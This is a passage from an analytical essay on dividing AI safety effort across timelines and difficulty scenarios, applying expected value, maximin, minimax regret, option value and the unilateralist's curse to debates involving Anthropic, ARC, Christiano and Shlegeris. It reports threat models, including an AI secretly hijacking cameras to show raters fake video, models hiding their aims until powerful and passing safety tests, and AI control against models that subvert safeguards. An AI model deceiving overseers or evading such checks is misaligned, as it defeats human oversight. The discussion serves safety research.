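People also have to divide their effort between short timelines, in which very capable AI arrives within a few years, and long ones. A project's value is again what it would achieve in each timeline, weighted by that timeline's probability, so the most useful project may be one designed for the less likely timeline.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance of very capable AI within three years and a 60% chance that it takes fifteen. She could pay for audit tools that will be ready in a year. They would add 0.2 points to the chance of survival on the short timeline, but only 0.05 on the long one, because others would have built similar tools by then. She could instead pay to train new researchers, which would add nothing on the short timeline and 0.15 points on the long one. Weighted by the probability of each timeline, the tools add 0.11 points to S and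 the training adds 0.09. She should therefore pay for the tools, even though she thinks the longer timeline is more likely.

A person can have more leverage on short timelines. Fewer people will have joined the field before the critical period, so each person already in it does a larger share of the work. Someone with useful contacts or expertise now can also use them before they go out of date. On long timelines, people can make slow investments, such as educating students, developing theory or changing laws, and learn from their mistakes. But many more people will probably be working on the problem by the end.

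The funder also learns, at least in part, which timeline is true just by waiting. If three years pass without very capable AI, she can spend the rest of her money on the long timeline, but if such AI arrives in the second year, the money she saved for later is useless. This favours spending on short timelines first, except where work for the long ones has to begin early. The same argument doesn't show which difficulty scenario to fund first, because waiting doesn't by itself show how hard alignment is.

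The AI Futures Project has spread its work across timelines. According to Hamamoto, the group chose the year in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, because its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought when the writing began that AI had a roughly even chance of advancing that fast. In *AI 2040*, AI research would be fully automated in 2030 without intervention, which reflects the equivalent view of his colleague Thomas Larsen. Kokotajlo still expects somewhat faster progress. With a scenario for each date, the group can give useful advice to readers who would otherwise reject it over its timing.

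People can also change the timeline. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues for replacing the current race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, to allow more time to solve alignment. Someone who assumed a short timeline might spend all her time on emergency measures and neglect an agreement that could lengthen it. If she instead gave the short timeline extra weight because her work matters more there, she could still count the value of making it less likely.

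## Decide how much extra weight the worst outcome gets

The comparisons so far have counted every failure as equally bad. Some people would instead prioritize the scenarios where failure would be worst, even if the same effort would raise the chance of success more in other scenarios. This only makes sense if failure is worse in some scenarios than in others.

Let v be the value of success and L_i the average value of what happens if people fail in scenario i. For this calculation, let s_i be the chance of avoiding any serious failure, including failures that people could recover from. One more unit of effort in scenario i then adds

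p_i · s_i′ · (v − L_i)

to expected value. The last factor, v − L_i, is the severity of failure. If failure means the same irreversible loss in every scenario, severity is the same everywhere and cancels out of the comparison. Extinction is no worse in the hard scenario than in the easy one. The hard scenario is more frightening because failure is more likely there, but s_i already covers that.

### When failure is worse in some scenarios

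Severity can change the allocation if failures in the easier scenarios tend to be partial or recoverable. Suppose success is worth 100 and an irreversible loss is worth 0. (These numbers, like those in all the worked examples below, are invented.) The middle and hard scenarios are equally likely, and a unit of effort raises the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points in the middle one and 0.8 in the hard one. If every failure is irreversible, the unit is worth almost twice as much in the middle scenario. But if people would recover fully from half of the failures in the middle scenario, failing there is worth 50 on average, so the severity is 50 instead of 100. The unit is then worth 0.75 in the middle scenario and 0.8 in the hard one, so it should go to the hard one.

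This pattern is plausible because developers have a chance to correct a model that misbehaves openly, but may have none with a model that hides its aims until it is very powerful.

Christiano said on the AXRP podcast (2021) that if people failed at alignment as badly as possible, humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential, but probably not all of it. Allowing for the chance of success, he guessed that misalignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse. If complete failure leaves a value of 5 instead of 0, severity falls from 100 to 95, which hardly matters when estimates of s_i′ could be wrong by a factor of ten.

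Some outcomes could also be worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* argues for measures to reduce the risk of particularly bad outcomes, as an alternative to the field's nearly exclusive focus on alignment. If failure in the hard scenario had an average value of −100, its severity would double to 200. In the example above, the hard scenario would then be the better choice (1.6 to 1.5) even if every failure in the middle scenario were irreversible.

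An average of −100 is a strong assumption, though. If the worst futures are worth −1,000 and extinction is worth 0, one failure in ten would have to end in such a future. These futures could also happen if alignment is easy, because a cruel government could use obedient AI systems to keep people in misery for a very long time. Someone who cares most about the worst outcomes might therefore work on preventing extreme concentrations of power, which could matter most when alignment is easy.

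### Three rules applied to one table

Multiplying severity by probability is still ordinary expected value. People who don't trust the probabilities can use other decision rules, some of which give the worst case much more weight. The table scores three actions under each scenario, from 0 (irreversible loss) to 100 (the best possible future). Each score is an average over the possible outcomes in that scenario.

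| Action | Easy | Middle | Hard | Average at equal probabilities | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research aimed at the middle scenario while building continues | 95 | 70 | 2 | 55.7 | 33 |
| Effort spread evenly while building continues | 96 | 58 | 6 | 53.3 | 29 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 35 | 38.3 | 56 |

The halt scores only 40 in the easy and middle scenarios because people lose or postpone most of the benefits of AI. It scores only 35 in the hard scenario because it may break down.

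Someone who maximises **expected value** multiplies each score by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. If the scenarios are equally likely, she chooses research aimed at the middle one.

Someone who follows **maximin** chooses the action whose lowest score is highest. The actions' lowest scores are 2, 6 and 35, so she chooses the halt.

Someone who follows **minimax regret** chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available in that scenario. The best scores in the three scenarios are 96, 70 and 35, so research aimed at the middle scenario has regrets of 1, 0 and 33, the even spread has 0, 12 and 29, and the halt has 56, 30 and 0. She therefore chooses the even spread, whose largest regret is 29.

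Each rule has a serious weakness. Expected value depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If the easy and middle scenarios are equally likely, the halt has the highest expected value when the hard scenario is more than about 56% likely. Two people who agree on every score in the table could disagree about halting because one puts the hard scenario at 45% and the other at 65%.

Under maximin, only the lowest score matters. A person who follows it would choose the halt even if the hard scenario had a one-in-a-million chance, and only evidence that ruled that scenario out completely could change her mind. Her choice also depends on comparing each action's average score within each scenario. All three actions could end in irreversible loss, so if she compared their worst single outcomes instead, each would score 0 and the three would tie.

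Minimax regret also leaves out probabilities, and another drawback is that the choice can depend on options nobody takes. Suppose a halt is politically impossible, so the planner removes it from the table. The best score in the hard scenario falls from 35 to 6. The greatest regret is now 4 for research aimed at the middle scenario and 12 for the even spread, so she switches to the research. Minimax regret also gives disaster no extra weight, because a drop from 35 to 6 counts the same as a drop from 96 to 67. Of the three rules, only maximin gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

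### When nobody can supply the probabilities

The economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret for public policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that researchers often get exact estimates of a policy's effects only by making strong assumptions that aren't credible. Credible assumptions give a range instead, so planners need a rule for choosing between ranges.

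Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 55% of patients and treatment B cures between 30% and 90%. A doctor who follows maximin gives everyone A because its lowest possible cure rate is higher. A doctor who follows minimax regret looks at how far each treatment could fall short of the other and prefers the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. A could cure up to 90 − 40 = 50 percentage points fewer patients than B, while B could cure up to 55 − 30 = 25 points fewer than A, so she prefers B.

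She can do better still by giving some patients each treatment. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that treating everyone the same way avoids one type of error entirely but risks a large error of the other type, whereas dividing the patients risks both and makes each smaller. Let M_A be the most by which A could beat B, and M_B the most by which B could beat A. To minimise her greatest regret, the doctor gives B to a share

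M_B / (M_A + M_B)

of the patients, which is two thirds in this example. The greatest regret is then M_A · M_B / (M_A + M_B), or about 17 points instead of 25. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that minimax regret always leads to a mixture when there are two actions, mixing is allowed, and the planner can't tell which action is better. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, extended the case for divided treatment to a large class of more complicated planning problems.

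Minimax regret offers a reason to spread research across difficulty scenarios that expected value does not. Suppose spending the full budget on the middle scenario would raise the chance of survival by 12 points, but only if that scenario is true. Spending it on the hard scenario would raise the chance by 4 points, again only if that scenario is true, and half the budget would achieve half as much in either case. If the two scenarios are equally likely, maximizing expected value puts the whole budget into the middle one. Minimax regret gives the middle scenario 75% and the hard one 25%, which limits the greatest regret to 3 points. But the split would be the same if the hard scenario had a probability of 1% or 90%, which is difficult to defend if the funder has any evidence about how likely each scenario is.

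A doctor who divides her patients between two treatments also gets a moderate overall result, which divided research can't produce. Some of her patients get the better treatment and others get the worse one, whereas humanity as a whole either survives or doesn't. A planner who had to choose between halting AI development and research aimed at the middle scenario could mix them only by tossing a weighted coin, since nobody can halt development in 37.5% of the world's future. A 62.5% chance of research would reduce the greatest expected regret from 33 to about 21, but after the toss everyone would face the full consequences of one action.

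A doctor who treats several groups of patients in turn can also learn from the early groups and adjust the share of later patients who get each treatment. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, calls this adaptive diversification. Safety researchers can do the same with models too weak to be dangerous, but not with a system whose failure would be irreversible.

Maximin provides another defence of spreading effort. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal about investors who know very little about the true odds. If the uncertainty is high and similar for every option, dividing money evenly comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. In the summary, doing nothing is one of the options, so it also gets only an even share, and uncertainty does not justify inaction.

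The doctor following maximin didn't divide her patients between the treatments, because both could do as badly as possible at the same time. Dividing improves the worst possible result only if the worst case isn't equally bad for every option. The uncertainty about alignment work also differs across scenarios. Researchers have tested methods for the easy scenario on many models, but they have never tried most methods for very hard alignment on a large model.

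A planner who can't name a single probability can often give a range. If she gives the hard scenario a probability between 20% and 50% and splits the rest equally between the other two, research aimed at the middle scenario has the highest expected value throughout that range, so she doesn't need a rule for complete ignorance. If her range runs up to 70%, the ranking changes within it, and she has to decide how cautious to be.

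### The worst case as a test of a technique

Much of the worst-case thinking in AI safety is not about how to divide effort. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano uses the worst case to test ideas for training AI. He thinks of an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he rejects or revises the algorithm. The story must be consistent with what he knows about the world, but it doesn't have to be likely.

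One of Christiano's examples is a form of training from human feedback. A model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos should get high ratings. The predictive model may come to understand the world better than the raters do. The AI could then find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people fake video, which they would rate higher than anything the AI could really achieve. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but the story was plausible, so the algorithm failed his test.

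He thought this approach could be faster than experiments, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passes. If none exists, he expected the search to reveal simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable.

Readers asked whether any algorithm could pass the test, and Christiano called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. How strict the test is depends on what counts as plausible. One commenter said that under a loose standard the test becomes ordinary paranoia about anything physically possible, while under a strict one it does little more than check typical cases. Christiano replied that the line does not have to be firm, because the aim is to make the most plausible remaining story less and less plausible.

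He didn't divide effort by the same standard. He wanted theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and he expected applied work to eventually need far more investment.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published later in 2021, separates several reasons for assuming the worst, which Shlegeris thought researchers often confused. The most important difference is whether anyone is trying to bring about the bad outcome. Suppose 1% of the plans an AI could propose are harmful in ways that human reviewers would miss. If the AI picked plans at random, there would be a 1% risk each time. If it is misaligned and searches for such plans, the risk is close to 100%, so assuming the worst is accurate. But the training process that produces the AI isn't trying to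 harm anyone. If half the models it might produce are aligned, there is a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

The same difference explains why maximin suits tests better than budgets. A funder who uses maximin to divide her budget plans as if an opponent will see her allocation and then choose the worst scenario for it. A misaligned AI could be such an opponent, but the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on how she spends her money. She should therefore assume the worst when she judges whether a safeguard will hold against a capable AI, and use probabilities when she decides how much to spend on each scenario.

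Shlegeris gives one reason to aim effort at bad scenarios, based on where effort improves the odds most rather than on how bad the outcome would be. On the logistic curve, effort does the most good when the chance of survival is near 50%. People who think the overall risk is 10% should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is 90% should work on ones that are better than they expect.

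One later reviewer of Shlegeris's post found it fairly banal and complained that it listed the reasons without bringing out the deep differences between them. Another said it had revealed a confusion they hadn't known they had. Shlegeris has since worked on AI control, in which researchers look for safe ways to get useful work from a model while assuming it is trying to subvert their safeguards. A developer can design safeguards on that assumption even while believing the model is probably harmless.

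Christiano makes the same separation between tests and budgets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Yet he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with only "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods, whereas someone who set budgets by the worst case would put most of the work into new methods.

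He also thinks one of the main arguments against joining a project like ARC is that developers haven't pushed existing methods to their limits. It is therefore fairly likely that those methods could work in principle but people will lose control anyway because they applied them badly. A commenter thought he was still too generous to existing methods, and saw no technique in use that had a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If the commenter is right, the probability of breakdown is far above 30%, and new methods deserve much more than a bit of effort.

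### Whether solutions to hard problems also work on easier ones

The strongest argument for working on hard scenarios does not depend on giving the worst outcome extra weight. A technique that works when alignment is very hard should also work when it is easier. Shlegeris compares this to cryptography. Cryptographers design codes as if somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe in easier cases. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than a realistic one.

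The argument can't apply to Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, where there is no technique to carry over to easier scenarios. The only solution there is not to build the system, and in the table above, halting is the best action if alignment is hard but the worst if it is easy or middling. Carry-over therefore supports research for scenarios where alignment is very hard but still possible more than it supports campaigns to stop development.

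To include it in the calculation, let r_ki be the rise in the chance of survival in scenario i from one more unit of project k. The value of that unit is

p_1 · r_k1 + p_2 · r_k2 + p_3 · r_k3

This replaces the earlier assumption that each piece of work helps in only one scenario. The funder now compares marginal returns between projects instead of between scenarios.

Suppose the easy, middle and hard scenarios are equally likely, and the chances of survival in them are 95%, 50% and 5%. Suppose also that in the hard scenario a solution exists but is very difficult to find. Project H looks for a technique that would make survival certain in all three scenarios. Success would add 5, 50 and 95 percentage points to the chances of survival, an average of 50. Project M looks for a technique that would make survival certain in only the easy and middle scenarios, so success would add an average of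 about 18 points. H is the better project unless M is at least 2.7 times as likely to succeed. If the funder had counted only the scenario each project was designed for, she would have chosen M once it was 1.9 times as likely to succeed.

H can lose this advantage if its technique is expensive. Developers might then use it only one time in five in the easy and middle scenarios, where cheaper methods would seem good enough. Success would add about 35 points on average, and M would again need to be only 1.9 times as likely to succeed to match H. If there were also only an even chance that the technique would be ready before very capable AI arrived, the average would drop to just under 18 points, and M would be slightly better even if both were equally likely to succeed.

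Christiano also rejects any algorithm that isn't competitive, meaning that developers who used it would fall behind those who didn't. This requirement makes a solution more useful if somebody finds one, but also harder to find.

ARC's researchers hope to watch a model's training, work out mechanically what the model is computing, use that to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher hopes for a "manageable alignment tax", but writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of one essential step, identifying the structure that training adds to a model. Because the method doesn't exist yet, nobody can estimate how large that tax would be.

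David Matolcsi, who left ARC's theory team in early 2025, became sceptical of the whole agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the difficulty that an explanation of a model would have to capture scheming reliably even when scheming doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't affect it either. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group's answers had become much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting. *ARC's research agenda* judges the mathematics sound but calls the safety benefit "still only a promise", and says the one concrete result so far could also help people train more capable models. If it does, r_ki could be negative in some scenarios.

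### Whether simple techniques help with harder problems

Anthropic makes the opposite claim, that work on simple techniques carries over to harder problems. It says its work on Constitutional AI, automated tests and debate would have been impossible without earlier work on learning from human feedback. It also says that better-behaved models can help with alignment research, and that other developers may invest in safety techniques if these also make models more useful.

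This carry-over raises the value of later work. Suppose a year spent on a simple technique adds 0.6 points to S directly and makes all later work on hard problems 10% more effective. If that later work would have added 4 points, the year adds 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 point in total. If people have only a 25% chance of having time for the later work, the expected total falls to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 points. Simple techniques are therefore most valuable as building blocks when people have a long time to build on them.

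The history Anthropic describes is good evidence that one technique can lead to the next, but every step in it involved models whose behaviour people could still check. Christiano doubts that the pattern will continue to the end. He wouldn't bet on learning to fix existing methods by watching them break down, since a model that tries to take over a government could be doing much the same thing as one that hacks a company to get a reward, only more capably. If existing methods do break down, he expects people to gain months or years to find new ones, probably not decades, so he wants them to do some of the thinking now. He cites his 2016 essay on alignment as evidence that early thinking can last, because he still thinks its description of future AI fits the systems of 2026 well.

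Some projects, such as a reliable test for deception, help in all three scenarios without depending on either kind of carry-over. Suppose such a test would raise the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points in the easy scenario, 1.0 in the middle one and 0.6 in the hard one, an average of about 0.63. A specialised project that adds 1.5 points only in the middle scenario averages 0.5, and one that adds 1.2 points only in the hard scenario averages 0.4. If the scenarios are equally likely, the test is the best use of the money, even though a specialised project would do more in the middle scenario and another would do more in the hard one. A funder who first divided her budget by scenario and then chose the best project for each share could miss the test.

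## Judge irreversible steps separately from research spending

A reliable test for deception would help however hard alignment turns out to be, so a funder can pay for one without knowing which scenario is true. Training a more capable model also takes effect in every scenario, but it may help in some and do great harm in another. The rules for dividing a research budget don't cover that decision.

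A company can spend 70% of its research money on the middle scenario and 30% on the hard one, but it can't train a model for the middle scenario alone. Let d_i be the change in the chance of survival that the step causes if scenario i is true. The change in S, the total chance of survival, is then

p_1 · d_1 + p_2 · d_2 + p_3 · d_3

where any d_i can be negative. A good research budget doesn't make this sum positive. Suppose a company's safety research adds 1 point to S and training its next model subtracts 3. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) The company lowers S by 2 points overall, even if it spreads its research sensibly. It would do better to keep the research and skip the training. If the research is impossible without the new model, the company should turn down both.

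### The objection to Anthropic's plan

In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's plan, one reader found the portfolio approach "weird" because work that makes sense in optimistic scenarios often trades off against work that makes sense in pessimistic ones. A company can safely keep training larger models with more computing power if deception is easy to spot and models turn out aligned almost by default, but doing so rapidly is very risky if alignment is nearly impossible or deception appears abruptly.

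As the reader understood it, Anthropic scales mainly because researchers need feedback from the most capable models, since some abilities appear only at a certain size. One Anthropic paper described models that almost never added three-digit numbers correctly until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy to 80%. The reader saw this as a reason to stop scaling, because dangerous abilities could appear just as unpredictably. The reader wanted Anthropic to find out instead how much of GPT-4's behaviour people could have predicted from its predecessor, GPT-3. The reader also complained that Anthropic favours scaling in every scenario, even the pessimistic one, where the purpose is to gather evidence for a warning. A company that scales for that purpose could easily build the dangerous system before it gives the warning.

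Another commenter, looking back in 2026, called this a "sad missed opportunity". The next improvements in AI will probably be much vaguer than learning to add, so the study the reader wanted is now harder and may be impossible. If that is right, going ahead has already deprived researchers of a chance to learn.

Anthropic's staff don't seem to have answered the objection directly, but two of their statements bear on it. In the same discussion, someone at the company wrote that abrupt changes in safety were "very possible", but that the company expected some continuity, because even changes that look abrupt tend to happen over roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. A developer who moved in smaller steps might therefore notice the change partway through. The writer didn't claim to be confident about this.

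The other statement is about how likely the bad case is. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* reports a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, about whether aligning superintelligence will require a pause of ten years or more. He put the probability at 2–5%, and agreed that 15% would be a crux, high enough to change the argument over strategy. The post gives at least a 60% chance that the problem is really hard, and calls Anthropic's racing "pretty crazy" even at 15%. Hatfield-Dodds added that he might go much higher on a slightly different claim, that the solution will take years of research with models stronger than today's. The difference matters because a halt before those models exist would also delay the research.

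### When the gain outweighs the risk

Suppose a step would add 10 points to the chance of survival in the easy and middle scenarios, which together have a probability of two thirds, and would subtract c points in the hard one. It raises S if

2/3 · 10 > 1/3 · c

so it is worth taking unless it costs more than 20 points in the hard scenario. If the hard scenario has probability p and the step adds g points in the others, the break-even cost is g · (1 − p)/p:

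| Probability of the hard scenario | Break-even cost if the step adds 10 points elsewhere | Break-even cost if it adds 1 point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 points (impossible) | 19 points |
| 15% | 57 points | 5.7 points |
| 33% | 20 points | 2 points |
| 60% | 6.7 points | 0.7 points |

A step can lose at most 100 points in the hard scenario, so someone who gives that scenario a 5% probability should always accept a 10-point gain elsewhere. At 15%, a large enough loss could outweigh the same gain. Hatfield-Dodds and his critic could therefore agree on all of a step's effects and still disagree about whether to take it. But even at 5%, a 19-point loss in the hard scenario would cancel a 1-point gain elsewhere, so a low probability of the hard scenario doesn't settle the matter by itself.

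The loss also can't exceed the chance of survival people already have. If that chance is only 5% in the hard scenario, the step can lower it by at most 5 points, far less than the break-even 20. If the hard scenario has a probability of one third, the step raises S by at least 6.7 − 1.7 = 5 points. The lower someone thinks the chance of survival is in the hard scenario, the more willing she should be to take risks that would be disastrous in it.

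This reasoning treats the 5% chance of survival as fixed, but in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario people survive only if nobody builds the dangerous system, so the chance depends on what developers do, including the one who is deciding. Suppose a general halt would raise survival in the hard scenario to 60%. If one developer's restraint raises the probability of a halt by h, going ahead lowers survival in that scenario by 55 · h percentage points. This loss exceeds 20 points when h is more than 20/55, or about 36%. The developer should therefore go ahead if h is below that threshold and hold back if it is above, even with the same model.

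A halt is a shared action, so its effects in the easier scenarios count too. If it also raised survival by 5 points in each of those, perhaps because companies had time to test more carefully, the threshold for h would fall to about 31%. If it lowered survival there by 10 points, because people went longer without AI's help against other dangers, the threshold would rise to 57%.

Few companies could raise the chance of a general halt by 36 points on their own. In the spring of 2022, Anthropic decided to use its first Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it, and several readers gave the company credit for that. OpenAI still released ChatGPT before the end of the year. One reader thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, merely training the model sped up the race. The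 episode is only weak evidence about h, because Anthropic was holding back a product rather than refusing to train a model and asking others to do the same. A leading company that publicly stopped, explained why and offered to let rivals verify it might have much more influence.

### The value of waiting

An AI developer can often postpone an irreversible step rather than take it now or rule it out forever. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions of this kind, such as whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, so an owner who expects to learn more about the land's worth has an extra reason to wait, because she can then use what she learns to decide whether to build. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, and it exists even if she isn't averse to risk.

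As an AI example, suppose success is worth 100, a world without advanced AI is worth 20 and catastrophe is worth 0. There is a one-third chance that alignment is hard, and if it is, building the system ends in catastrophe. Waiting for a test lowers the value of any outcome people survive by 5, so success after a wait is worth 95 and going without advanced AI is worth 15. If the test detects the hard scenario, nobody builds the system.

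- Going ahead now is worth 2/3 · 100 = 66.7.
- Waiting for a test that always detects the hard scenario is worth 2/3 · 95 + 1/3 · 15 = 68.3.
- Waiting for a test that detects it half the time, with no false alarms, is worth 2/3 · 95 + 1/6 · 15 = 65.8.

Waiting is better than going ahead only if the test detects the hard scenario more than two thirds of the time. False alarms matter even more, since each one prevents a success. Even with perfect detection, waiting is worse if the test wrongly flags more than about 3% of safe systems as unsafe and people never correct the mistake. If the hard scenario were less than 25% likely, no test would be good enough to justify waiting.

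The value of a world without advanced AI affects these results as much as the quality of the test does. If that value were 60 instead of 20, a test that caught only 18% of hard cases would be worth waiting for. Two people who agree about the risk and the test could therefore disagree about waiting because one places a higher value on a world without advanced AI.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same theory to ordinary companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that faces a cost it can't recover should generally demand more than a positive expected return before it commits. Instead of committing or simply waiting, it can run a pilot, which costs a limited amount and lets it learn something it couldn't learn by watching from outside. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that a delay counts as an option only if the company has a credible right to act later, a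 limited downside and a real decision to make then.

AI developers may lack all of these. If a company waits, a rival may build the system first, and the company's decision will no longer matter. A pilot of a model that could escape control does not have a limited downside, unlike a pilot whose worst result is a wasted software licence. And if investors have already paid for the next model, the company may intend to release it whatever the test finds, which would make the test worthless.

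### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling

Waiting only helps if people learn something from it. In the example, waiting without learning anything lowers the value from 66.7 to 63.3. The dispute between Anthropic and its LessWrong critic is largely about this. Anthropic expects to learn from larger models, while the critic thought people could learn a lot by studying the models they had.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which. People learn about it both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but they can never scale it back down. Scaling up therefore risks locking in something harmful, while waiting postpones any benefits. The firm in charge also has different interests from society, because it may gain more than society does if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad.

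They prove that a regulator can get the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever extra information the firm has, and for every degree of excessive risk-taking the model allows. When a firm goes more slowly than the cap, society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology herself, because even a reckless firm must have found a reason to be cautious. If there are finitely many possible levels of technology, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace.

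A small step can be better than either a large one or none. Suppose the developer in the earlier example first trains a slightly more capable model, and the delay lowers the value of any outcome that avoids catastrophe by 2. If alignment is hard, the small model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't cause one, it has an 80% chance of revealing the problem in time. The plan is worth 2/3 · 98 + 1/3 · 0.9 · 0.8 · 18, or about 69.7, which is more than the value of going straight ahead or even of waiting for a perfect test.

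The result depends on the small model being informative. If deception appears only above a certain level of ability, each small step could look fine until the last one. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. But that absence of harm is weak evidence against the hard scenario. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone could enforce them.

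They add that going slowly also gives researchers more time to make the technology safe. In an extended version of their model, a bad technology can become good over time, but this happens more slowly the further the firm has scaled it up.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the same problem from the developer's side. The developer has a system that is ready to launch but doesn't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Safety work lowers the risk, and each time it falls by another fifth, the developer runs a test that the system fails with probability equal to the current risk. She does better by using the results to decide when to launch than by fixing a date in advance, because she can launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures.

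Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but bad at telling moderate risks apart. If the risk stayed constant, five passes in a row would be more than 1,800 times as likely at a 10% risk as at an 80% risk, but only 1.8 times as likely as at a 20% risk. Bostrom's assumption about failures is also generous, since a model hiding its aims could pass every test.

### Taking the same risk many times

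Developers won't face this decision only once, since each generation of models leads to another. If a step carries a probability r of irreversible loss, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n steps is

(1 − r)^n

Ten steps with a 5% risk each leave a 60% chance of survival, and twenty leave 36%. To keep the chance at 90% over ten steps, developers would have to limit the risk per step to about 1%. If five companies each take ten steps at 1%, the chance of survival is again only 60%, even though each company could truthfully call its own risk small.

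A series of steps can end in near-certain ruin even if each step looks worthwhile. If each step carries a 5% risk of ruin and makes the future 10% more valuable when it succeeds, taking it multiplies expected value by 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore accept every step. After a hundred steps, expected value has grown about eightyfold, but the chance that anyone has survived is 0.6%. Deciding when to stop requires judging the whole series, including how many further steps people expect to take.

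This calculation bears on a hope that Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, expressed in *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*. Speaking for himself, he accepted that current methods won't control an unboundedly powerful system. But he wondered whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155, which could then help align one at 160, and so on. The aim would be to reach a system capable of a "pivotal act", an intervention that stops anyone from building reckless AI and so gives people time to do the rest carefully. Going from 150 to 200 takes ten such steps. If each step has a 95% chance of working, all ten work 60% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all ten work 90% of the time. Thomas's question about how capable an AI has to be for a pivotal act is therefore important, since a lower threshold means fewer steps and less accumulated risk.

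However, the risks may not be independent. If the 5% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a method works on systems smarter than people, the first step may settle it. In the extreme case, either the first step is fatal or all ten are safe, and the chance of surviving them all is 95%. Repetition is most dangerous when each generation brings new ways to fail, which people should expect if each model has abilities its predecessor lacked.

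### The most optimistic developer moves first

Anthropic's argument for working on the easier scenarios assumed that this work could raise the odds of survival by some percentage points. Another LessWrong reader saw a problem with taking risks for a gain that nobody knows exists. Even if developers form reasonable views about how hard alignment is, their estimates will contain errors, and those who happen to err toward optimism will see the strongest case for speeding up AI in return for better odds in scenarios of medium difficulty.

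This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can take a step that affects them all, and each acts on her own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, even when nobody is reckless and they all want what is best for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

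Suppose a harmful step has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would mistakenly think the step beneficial 16% of the time. At least one developer would make this mistake 58% of the time in a group of five, and 82% of the time in a group of ten. If the five went ahead only when a majority agreed, they would take the harmful step about 3% of the time. Without a vote, the five developers could bring the group's chance of a mistake back down to 16% if each acted only when their estimate was above about 0.8, instead of above zero.

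A vote helps less when everyone makes the same error. AI developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so an unsafe model that passes one company's tests might pass the others' too. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would decide. If the true value of a step were +1, at least one of the five developers would block it 58% of the time.

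*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the practical lesson and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support a rule of deferring to the group. That is a fair reason not to apply such a rule to everything, but history is a poor guide to irreversible steps on this scale because people could recover from past mistakes and nobody would be left to record a fatal one.

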